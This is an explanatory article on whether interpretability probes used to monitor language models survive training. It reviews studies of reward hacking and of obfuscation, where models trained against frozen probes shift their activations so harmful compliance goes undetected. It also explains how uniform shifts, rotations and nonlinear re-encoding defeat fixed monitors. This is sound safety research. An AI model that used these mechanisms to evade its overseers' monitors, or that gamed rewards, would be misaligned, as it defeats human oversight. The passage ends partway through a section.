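# Can a model's internal signals disappear in training when nothing penalises being monitored?

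## What a probe reads, and what it means for a signal to disappear

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from a neural network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, spot deceptive answers and flag harmful requests. Probes are attractive as monitors because a model's text may not show everything that its internals do. But developers keep training their models, and a probe fitted to one version may fail on the next.

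Such a failure can have two causes. One is detector pressure, meaning any part of the training objective that rewards a lower probe score. Training may then lower the score while the unwanted behaviour continues, which is called obfuscation (the term doesn't imply intent). The other is incidental loss, in which ordinary training, with no probe in the objective, moves, weakens or removes the signal the probe was reading. The difference matters for policy because developers can avoid detector pressure by leaving probes out of training, but this would not prevent any incidental loss.

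Public debate has centred on detector pressure. Some safety writers hold that developers should never train on interpretability signals, and call doing so "the most forbidden technique". A LessWrong post, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, discusses a method developed by the interpretability company Goodfire that uses probes as reward signals. The post argues that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method until none is left. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that train models on probe scores while refitting the probes, and presents the results as evidence against a categorical ban. This debate does not settle what happens to a probe that nobody trains against.

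### From activations to a score

A neural network processes its input in successive stages, or layers. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then computes a vector for every token position, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the activation, h for short. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset:

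score = w·h + b

To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, records the activations at a chosen layer, and uses a standard method such as logistic regression to find the w and b that best separate positive from negative examples. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers, so its boundary can curve. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both kinds and cautions that a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, which does not by itself show that the model uses the property in its computation.

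Only the component of h along w affects a linear probe's score. As Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, an activation can move any distance perpendicular to w without changing the score. Much can therefore change inside a model while the probe's score stays the same.

Two measures of a probe's success recur in the literature. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of positive examples that score above this threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that do.

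Tsatsos, for example, trained probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming vocabulary (such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person). Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens at one layer and fitted a logistic regression. On types of prompt left out of training, probes for four language models reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes picked up something beyond the words. On a second collection of prompts, however, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The direction w picks up whatever happened to separate the training examples, even if the probe was meant to detect something else. Here, that was partly the appearance of harm.

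### What training does to a probe

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further on narrower data such as example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely. Each of these procedures adjusts the network's weights step by step to improve a numerical objective, often by minimising a loss.

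Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a weight θ changes as follows:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)

The gradient counteracts the shrinkage from weight decay only if the loss depends on the weight. Otherwise, the weight decays exponentially. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, such a weight halves in about 69,000 steps.

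Training changes a model's weights, and so its activations. To test whether a signal has survived, we can apply a frozen probe, which keeps the w and b fitted to the old model, or fit a fresh probe to the new model's activations. A property is decodable if a fresh probe of a stated kind can read it at a stated layer. Drift occurs when a representation changes in a way that can mislead a frozen probe but leaves the property decodable. Erasure occurs when the property is no longer decodable, so the fresh probe fails too.

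### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. Positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and negative examples around (−1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. This scatter represents all the other ways inputs differ, since the network always returns the same activation for the same input. The probe reads the first coordinate and raises an alarm when it is above 0.

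Tsatsos gives the relevant formula, a standard one from signal detection theory. Let d′ be the distance between the two class means along the probe's direction, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 enters because AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the spread of one. In the example d′ is 2/0.5 = 4, which gives an AUC of 0.998. The table follows the probe through four changes, each applied separately to the original arrangement.

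| Change to the activations | AUC, frozen probe | Recall, frozen probe | False-positive rate, frozen probe | AUC, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Means rotate by 30° | 0.993 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0.998 |
| Means rotate by 90° | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.998 |
| Both classes shift by −2 along the first coordinate | 0.998 | 2.3% | almost 0% | 0.998 |
| Means shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.61 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0.61 |

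Rotating the means by an angle multiplies d′ by the cosine of that angle. The cosine falls slowly at first, so a turn of 30 degrees, within the range of 17 to 35 that Tsatsos measured between real models and their successors, barely lowers this probe's AUC. At 60 degrees the AUC is still 0.92. At 90 degrees the classes differ only in the second coordinate, which the frozen probe does not use, so its scores no longer separate them. The classes are still as far apart as before the rotation, and a newly trained probe separates them easily.

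The shift instead lowers the scores of both classes together, so their order is preserved and AUC doesn't change. But the positive examples now centre on −1, below the threshold, and 97.7% of them raise no alarm. False alarms stop as well, so an operator who watched only the alarm log would see fewer alarms and could mistake this for an improvement.

Shrinking the means is the only change in the table that a fresh probe cannot undo. A probe's performance depends on the gap between the means relative to the scatter. If the scatter had also shrunk tenfold, AUC and recall would both have kept their original values.

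AUC therefore misses a shift that disables the monitor, while recall can miss a collapse in the probe's ability to discriminate. If the means shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 and both classes then move up by 2, recall rises to nearly 100% because almost every input, harmless or not, triggers the alarm. Tsatsos found a threshold failure with real prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, although the same probes ranked those toxic prompts above ordinary instructions with AUCs of at least 0.94. The data had changed rather than the model, but the arithmetic is the same.

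Some studies, including *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), also report recall at a chosen false-positive rate, such as 1%. This recall can reflect a shift in the probe's scores if the evaluator keeps the old threshold for the new model. If the evaluator picks a new threshold to hit 1% again, the shift doesn't show up in recall, just as it doesn't in AUC.

### Five different outcomes

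When a probe stops working, or a behaviour it once tracked stops appearing, at least five different things may have happened inside the network.

The representation may only have moved, as in the rotated and shifted rows of the table. Retrained probes recovered most of the performance lost after routine updates to two language models, so Duan concluded that the representation had usually moved.

Training may instead have re-encoded the property in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. For example, the positive examples could cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative examples around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the same scatter as before. Both classes are then symmetric around zero along any direction, so every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A probe that checks the sign of the two coordinates' product still classifies about 96% of examples correctly.

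Real networks do use nonlinear formats. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a linear probe can also fail because its labels were badly chosen. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but by ownership rather than colour. Colour follows from ownership combined with whose turn it is, and this combination has the same crossed layout as the four clusters above.

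A third possibility is that the signal has become too weak to read, as in the last row of the table. The two classes still differ on average, but the difference is small compared with the other variation at that layer. Weight decay, for example, could cause this if it shrinks the weights that carry the signal while the loss keeps the others from shrinking.

The signal may also have disappeared from the probe's layer but survived in another. The studies that Lee and colleagues review mostly find that linear probes work best in the middle of the network, and one broad investigation of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy found that performance peaked at the 15th of 28 layers. Further training may move that peak. A property can also move to a different token position, because the attention mechanism copies information between positions. A monitor at the original location would then detect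 little, though a new probe a few layers away might work well.

Finally, the property may remain as decodable as before even though the model no longer uses it, so researchers test decodability and use separately. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three grades of evidence. Weak decodability means that a linear probe predicts the property on new examples similar to those it was trained on. Strong decodability means that the prediction still holds when the experimenter deliberately changes the facts on which the property depends. Steerability means that editing the activations changes the model's behaviour to match. For instance, the experimenter edits them to represent a mug as higher than it is, then checks whether the model acts as if the mug were there.

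In practice, a signal can meet one of these grades without meeting another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, probes could read the property about equally well at every layer, but interventions had an effect only in a narrow region. In part of BAGEL, probes could read the property in particular layers, but interventions along a single direction had no effect. The same gap can develop during training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed a behaviour long before it altered the representations behind it. A probe used for monitoring then stays accurate on its original labels while its score becomes less and less useful for predicting what the model will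 do.

### Why erasure is relative to a layer and a reader

A signal re-encoded in a nonlinear form counts as erased for linear probes but not for nonlinear ones. A signal that moves to another layer counts as erased only at the old layer. Any useful definition of erasure must be relative to the probe and the layer, for a reason that comes from information theory.

The data-processing inequality states that no function of a representation R can carry more information about a property T than R does: I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R), where I is mutual information and f is any function. In a deterministic network, each layer, taken across all token positions, is a function of the previous layer. So no layer can add information about the input, and whatever a probe decodes late in the network was already present in the text in some form. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also argue in *Information-Theoretic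 Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a network gives every sentence a distinct representation, that representation keeps all the information in the sentence, because the words could in principle be recovered from it.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different final states. They treat the distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by finding weights for which it is not zero. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in the zero set, and they show that a finite number of gradient steps cannot move the weights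 into it. In a test on 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, they found no two prompts with the same final state in any model. They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

The theorem is of little practical use to a monitor, even though, taken at face value, it would make erasure impossible, at least for properties that the prompt determines. It guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much, and in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair were 0.001 apart. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds. Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt from its activations needs the states at every position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the same difficulty, that the hidden states allow only one answer but computing it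 efficiently is hard. Even a successful recovery yields only the prompt, which the monitor's operator usually already has.

*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains a problem familiar to neuroscientists. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Likewise, a probe of unlimited power applied to a language model's early layers would do the recognising itself. It might detect harmful requests perfectly without revealing whether the model represents them as harmful.

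What can appear and disappear during training is information that a limited reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Choose a class V of permitted readers, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise, measured as negative log-probability, that any reader in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

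I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message that contains the enemy's full plans. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes much of the information usable. A network's layers can also make information usable, which is why a linear probe may fail at layer 2 and succeed at layer 15. Training can make that information unusable again. In these terms, a property is erased at a layer when I_V from the layer's activations to the property has fallen close to zero for the chosen class V.

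Researchers disagree about how to choose V. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. Others prefer simple probes, since a complex one may learn the task from the labels on its own. The amount of labelled data also limits what a probe can detect. In theory, the vectors of BERT, an early language model, hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fixed word vectors that ignore context. But when Pimentel and colleagues measured this with trained probes, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, which they attributed to the finite training sets. A fresh probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence of erasure if the probe was trained on a few hundred examples than if it was trained on many thousands. Lee and colleagues ask that any claim of linear decodability specify the model,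 the location, the property, the data and how much error it tolerates. A claim of erasure needs the same details, since it denies a claim of linear decodability.

Linear probes are useful for monitoring because they take little compute and test for information in a form that the rest of the network could use with little further work. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a neuroscience paper, describes linearly decodable information as "explicit" because a single downstream neuron could read it out directly. Layers in artificial networks similarly take weighted sums of the activations they receive. A linear probe can miss information that isn't linearly decodable until later layers transform it, and the network may still act on a property after a change hides it from the probe.

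## How training against a detector changes the signal

Developers can use a probe's score in training in two ways. They can add it to the loss and differentiate through it, so each training step pushes the activations themselves towards a lower score. Or they can subtract it from the reward in reinforcement learning, where it affects only which of the model's answers become more likely. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the two methods correspond to two terms of a single derivative.

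Write s(y) for the probe's score on an answer y, θ for the model's weights, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. A change in the weights can alter the average score by changing what the model writes, or by changing the activations it computes on a given text. The derivative with respect to θ has a term for each:

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇s(y)]

Penalising the detector's score, s(y), through the reward uses only the text term of the gradient, E[s(y) ∇log π(y|x)]. Putting the score in the loss adds the activation term, E[∇s(y)], which lowers an answer's score without changing its text.

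### The score as a loss term

A linear probe's score is z = w·h + b, and here a positive z counts as harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies a hinge loss to each token:

L = max(0, 1 + z)

The loss reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. Its gradient with respect to the activation is

∂L/∂h = w if z > −1, and 0 otherwise

Every activation that scores above this margin of −1 therefore gets the same push, in the direction −w, whether the text is harmful or benign. Each training step covered the model's answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, so benign tokens above the margin were pushed too.

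Training cannot move activations one at a time, because it changes weights that all inputs share. Suppose the last operation before the probe is h = Wx. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −η Σ w xᵢᵀ, summed over the tokens above the margin. For any input x′, including one that was not in the batch, the activation then changes by

Δh(x′) = −η (Σ xᵢ·x′) w

The change always lies along w, and its size depends on how much x′ overlaps with the inputs in the batch. If the layer's inputs share a large common component, these overlaps are positive and similar in size, so harmful and benign activations move together. Gradients for earlier weights pass through more layers, so their effect is less uniform.

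In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the average hinge loss is 1.10 with harmful examples as the positive class. Shifting both classes by −2 cuts the loss to 0.10 and leaves the probe catching only 2.3% of the harmful examples. If the model instead replaced every harmful answer with a benign one without changing its representation, the loss would fall only to 0.20, so this objective does not favour better behaviour over a shift.

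Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a slightly different loss. They added λp to the ordinary language-modelling loss, where p is a logistic probe's probability of toxicity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is λp(1 − p)w, so it still points along the probe's direction, w, but shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. They also averaged the activations of all tokens in a batch before scoring them, so every token, toxic or not, received the same gradient from the penalty.

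### Frozen and continually updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether refitting the probe during training prevents this shift. The harmfulness experiments started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. The probe read layer 19. An additional penalty kept the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to the original model's, but it would not prevent a shift that later layers ignore, because such a shift would leave those predictions unchanged.

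In one condition, the probe stayed frozen. In another, the researchers updated it after every training step, starting from its current weights. In a third, they discarded it after every step and trained a new one from scratch. The table gives the results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is an automated rating, from 0 to 1, of the model's answers to 40 harmful requests. The fresh-probe AUC comes from the best layer in each case.

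| Probe during training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, AUC of fresh probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, AUC of fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continually updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Training against the frozen probe produced obfuscation, since the probe loss fell to zero while both models still complied with many harmful requests. The average scores of harmful and benign answers dropped together until the harmful average crossed the fixed threshold, as expected from the gradient.

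Updating the probe changed the models' behaviour much more than leaving it fixed. A uniform shift in the activations no longer evades the probe once the researchers refit it, because the threshold moves with the activations. The safer answers weren't always good. The models seldom refused outright, and many of their answers were disrupted text or harmless reinterpretations of the request.

Fresh probes did about as well after training as before, under all three conditions. The same held for honesty in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that the researchers trained against continually updated deception probes. With a single linear probe, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63, while a fresh probe's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. These tests mostly used labelled answers from existing datasets, so they show that the model still separates honest from dishonest text when reading it. That is a little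 easier than detecting dishonesty in what the trained model now writes.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same pattern. Frozen probes failed because activations moved across their fixed boundary, but newly trained linear probes still separated the classes at every layer. The paper's design is so similar to the later study's that the two should probably count as one piece of evidence.

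Wehner and Fritz found small effects in the same direction. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments, with and without the probe penalty. The original probe's AUC was 0.974 without the penalty and 0.942 with it, while retrained probes reached 0.958 without it and 0.973 with it. Wehner and Fritz think that training mainly lowered the scores and left their order intact, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The share of toxic responses also barely changed, from 38% without the penalty to 35% with it. They ran each condition once, so differences this small could be noise.

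### How far the representation turns

Besides the shift, the updated and retrained probes in the harmfulness experiments rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original probe's direction. The angle between two probes can greatly overstate how far the representation has turned, so this doesn't show that the class means turned by 90 degrees, which would make a frozen probe useless. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples from the same, unchanged model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, which corresponds to about 76 degrees. Probes can differ this much because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions separate the same two classes.

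The difference between the class means depends less on such chance details of fitting. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiments and tracked this difference instead. Training through the probe rotated it by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 in Llama. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training steps, whether or not they refitted the probe used for training. Newly fitted linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86.

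This fall in AUC rules out a pure shift, which would have left AUC unchanged. Training must also have altered how the two classes differ along w. After 400 steps on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. An operator still using the probe would have done better to reverse its ranking, but could have learned this only by testing it with new labels.

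However, a probe can still work after a large rotation if the part of the difference between the means that lies along w remains. In one comparison, Fel and colleagues computed the harmfulness score on a frozen copy of the original model and used it only as a reward. The difference between the means in the trained Mistral still rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe had an AUC of 0.84.

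### When a fresh linear probe also fails

In all of these language-model experiments, fresh linear probes recovered most of the signal. Fel and colleagues showed with images that pressure on a representation can do more than move it. They trained DINOv2, a vision model, to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where every landbird was over land and every waterbird over water. They then penalised the classifier's reliance on the background, measured by how much its output responds to the background direction in its activations. This penalty targets the use of a property rather than its score, but it also acts along a direction they had chosen in advance.

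When they kept that direction fixed, the model encoded the background along a different one. A simplified linear model explains why. Let a projection P remove the penalised direction before the output, let u be the output weights, and let δ be the error on each example. The encoder's weights on the background feature x_b then change at the rate

dW_b/dt = −(Pu) E[δx_b]

Removing a useful feature leaves errors that correlate with it, so E[δx_b] is not zero. A new encoding immediately starts to grow along Pu, the direction that the output already depends on, and keeps growing until the errors no longer correlate with the background. As long as a feature improves task performance, training against a single direction tends to move the feature elsewhere.

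Recomputing the penalised direction during training can prevent this, but then the signal may actually disappear. Some of the penalties include the size of the background component, so the model can reduce them by no longer encoding the background. This apparently happened when the penalty was applied at the last layer, since even a newly trained nonlinear probe failed to detect the background there.

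At a middle layer, Fel and colleagues tried an erasure method that equalises the average activations of the two classes. A fresh linear probe then reached an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. The classes still differed in how their coordinates varied together, and within two layers the network had turned this difference back into a linear one. A linear monitor at the middle layer would have indicated that the background was gone, even though later layers could still use it.

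The language-model runs showed no sign of such re-encoding. Nonlinear probes had an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones, about the same gap as in a model trained without any penalty on harm.

### The score as a penalty on reward

In reinforcement learning, let r(y) be the task reward for an answer and λs(y) the probe penalty. The standard policy-gradient formula, which *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) traces to Williams's work in 1992, then gives the update direction

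E[(r(y) − λs(y) − c) ∇log π(y|x)]

where c is a baseline, often the average net reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. The quantity in brackets is the answer's advantage, A. If it is positive, training makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

When the probe's score is used as a penalty in the reward, it enters the policy gradient as a fixed number, computed once for each answer. Only log π is differentiated, so no gradient passes through the probe. The penalty also doesn't directly reward a uniform shift in activations, because all the answers in a group come from the same weights, and subtracting the same constant from each of their scores leaves every advantage unchanged. With the hinge loss, a uniform shift can reduce the loss to zero.

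Activations can move all the same, because the model uses the same weights to choose its words and to compute the activations that the probe reads. After one update with learning rate η, the score of a fixed text y′ changes by approximately

Δs(y′) ≈ η Σ Aᵢ ∇s(y′)·∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

This is zero only if the weight changes that make the sampled answers more or less likely cancel out in their effect on the score. The formula doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative, but raising an answer's probability tends to strengthen the internal activity that made its words likely. If low-scoring answers share activity that points away from w, reinforcing them can strengthen that activity on other texts, including ones the model wrote before the penalty began.

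### Measured shifts under reward penalties

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured this effect in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on coding problems whose grading had a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the task. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. A probe at layer 22 of 36 monitored the answers, and in the standard setup each flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data.

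The shift is the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model, with the same text run through both. Scores range from 0 to 1. Because the text is the same, the shift reflects a change in the activations, not in what the model writes. The probe was a small nonlinear network, so it has no single direction w, but a negative shift still means that the activations moved in a way that lowered its output.

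The mean shift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) with a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to exploit the loophole. The penalty from this in-domain probe produced a shift of −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) in new runs with other seeds. When they repeated the original three seeds, the shift was 0.0 (−0.01 to 0.01). They suggest the probe worked there because it closely matched what those runs would otherwise have learned. This is hard to confirm with only three seeds, and developers can rarely afford to run the same training twice.

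The in-domain probe also suppressed reward hacking on new seeds, even as its scores shifted, so a fall in score under a penalty doesn't prove that the model is concealing anything. In one run with a more sensitive setting of the deception probe, no reward hacking occurred, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers. Over 400 steps, the penalty reduced these false alarms almost to zero, but it also reduced the probe's recall on known examples of hacking from 89% to 48%.

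A comparison with scores from runs without a penalty would be most useful in Wong and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis, but that analysis covers only runs trained against the probe. The nearest substitute is a set of runs in which they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, and these runs showed no shift.

Dropping flagged answers affects training differently from penalising them. Suppose four answers each receive a reward of 3, and the probe flags two of them. A penalty of 3 leaves net rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so training makes the unflagged answers more likely and the flagged ones less likely. If training drops the flagged answers instead, the remaining two have equal rewards, so it makes neither more likely. A low probe score keeps an answer in the batch but gives it no advantage over the others there. Some of the runs that dropped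 flagged answers still ended in reward hacking, so the model can learn the unwanted behaviour without a general fall in the probe's scores. This makes it more likely that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the shifts.

Wong and colleagues note that their result contradicts earlier work, which had not found such shifts under ordinary reward penalties. Fel and colleagues also saw little change in AUC when they used the harmfulness probe only as a reward. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, against 0.87 in a control run without a harm penalty. Both findings could be true of the same model, because Wong and colleagues measured the average score, and a uniform shift in scores changes the average but not the AUC.

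In Fel and colleagues' second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the instructions forbade the model to read the file containing the exact number. The experiment measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples and depends on a threshold. Training with gradients through the probe cut the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, while the other variants ended between 0.87 and 0.90. In one of those variants, the score came from the activations of a separate, frozen model, so the trained model was not rewarded for lowering scores on its own activations, but its probe still lost accuracy. Much of the decline under reward penalties may therefore be drift that would happen without any pressure on the probe.

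A second experiment by Wehner and Fritz offers another hint of this. They used scores only to pick the better and worse of several answers, then trained the model to prefer the better one. Retrained probes reached an AUC of 0.926 when the scores came from a probe, but only 0.770 when they came from a text classifier, so the loss was greater in the run where training didn't use a probe. Each version was run only once, so this is little more than a reason to look for incidental loss.

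Training on one channel can also affect another that developers deliberately left alone. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training only on a model's final outputs can still make its written reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe outputs more likely, so that training reinforces both.

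### Marks of detector pressure

Both routes suggest patterns that could help separate detector pressure from other causes of probe failure. One is a change in activations that lies mostly along the probe's direction, w, and lowers the probe's score. In the loss route, the activation gradient lies exactly along w. Such a change is unlikely to arise by chance, because each activation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a change in a random direction would typically have only about 1/64 of its length along w. However, ordinary training doesn't move activations at random, and it may also move them along w.

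Training against a detector also concentrates the change near the monitored layer. Wong and colleagues trained probes at five layers but penalised only the score at layer 22. The score fell strongly there and somewhat at layer 18, but it did not fall at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. Reinforcement learning without a detector can distribute change differently. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the largest change in any tracked feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27, so it grew towards the output instead of peaking in the middle.

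This mark is less reliable when the score is part of the training loss. Fel and colleagues penalised the score at layer 19, but the original probes deteriorated from about layer 6 onwards, so moving the old monitor a few layers away would not have helped. The gradient passes backwards through all the layers before the probe and changes their weights, and later layers receive the altered activations.

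Detector pressure should also have a larger effect when the penalty is stronger. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward early in training, before hacking emerged. Scores tended to fall further in runs with a higher ratio (r = −0.24). The correlation is statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation between runs. Under the most extreme setting, a double-weight penalty proportional to the score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Among the collapsed runs that were trained against probes, the average shift in score was −0.62.

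Adding or removing the pressure while keeping everything else the same gives clearer evidence. Fel and colleagues started from a loss that used a frozen copy of the model to score its outputs, then added a hinge loss on the trained model's own activations and changed nothing else. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. They ran each setting only once, but the drop was large in both models.

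## How ordinary fine-tuning moves a signal away from its probe

Researchers have also tested frozen probes after training that made no reference to them. Some probes work almost as well as before, while others fail completely. New probes trained after fine-tuning usually work, so most of the damage in these studies is drift.

### Why later layers can adapt and a frozen probe cannot

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It computes an activation h = Wx from an input x, then an output y = Vh. Take any invertible matrix A, such as a rotation, and replace W with AW and V with VA⁻¹. The activation becomes Ah, but the output stays the same:

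(VA⁻¹)(AW)x = VWx

The task loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for every choice of A. The factor A⁻¹ in the later layer cancels the change in h, but a frozen probe has no such correction, so its score becomes w·(Ah) + b. If A rotates the two classes in the earlier example by 90 degrees, the network performs as before, but the probe's AUC falls to 0.5.

Nonlinearities limit which changes later layers can undo, but transformers still allow many such changes. They pass a running sum, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the stream and adjusting all these matrices to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. Fel and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which many solutions meet a task objective equally well but represent or rely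 on different concepts.

Coordinates can differ greatly between independently trained models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this with linear probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. The transferred probes performed at chance on the main tasks and averaged an AUC of only 0.64 on an additional safety test.

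Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so it does not choose new coordinates at random. In the linear network, the loss is flat along changes in A, which means that its gradient neither drives such a change nor reverses one. Activations move mainly because the network is learning something else. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on a training example x. By the same derivation as for the probe loss, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the activation of any other input x′ by

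Δh(x′) = −η(x·x′)Vᵀδ

and the probe's score changes by

Δs(x′) = −η(x·x′)(Vw)·δ

Vw is the change in the output when the activation moves along w, so the score moves if the probe's direction influences the outputs that the new task trains. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the activation along Vᵀδ, and any overlap with w is a side effect, whereas detector pressure through the loss pushes it exactly along w.

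### How often routine updates disable a monitor

Duan measured this side effect in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four monitors. The harmfulness monitor detected harmful prompts, the privacy monitor detected personal information in text, and the refusal monitor separated the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. The fourth monitor distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. Duan trained linear probes on the activation at the prompt's last token at six layers, with five probes per layer, each using a different subsample of the training data.

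Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BC, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BC. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on refusals and one on rewriting text to remove personal information, and tested each both as a separate component and merged into the weights. For the seventh update, QLoRA, Duan trained a refusal adapter on a model already quantised to four bits.

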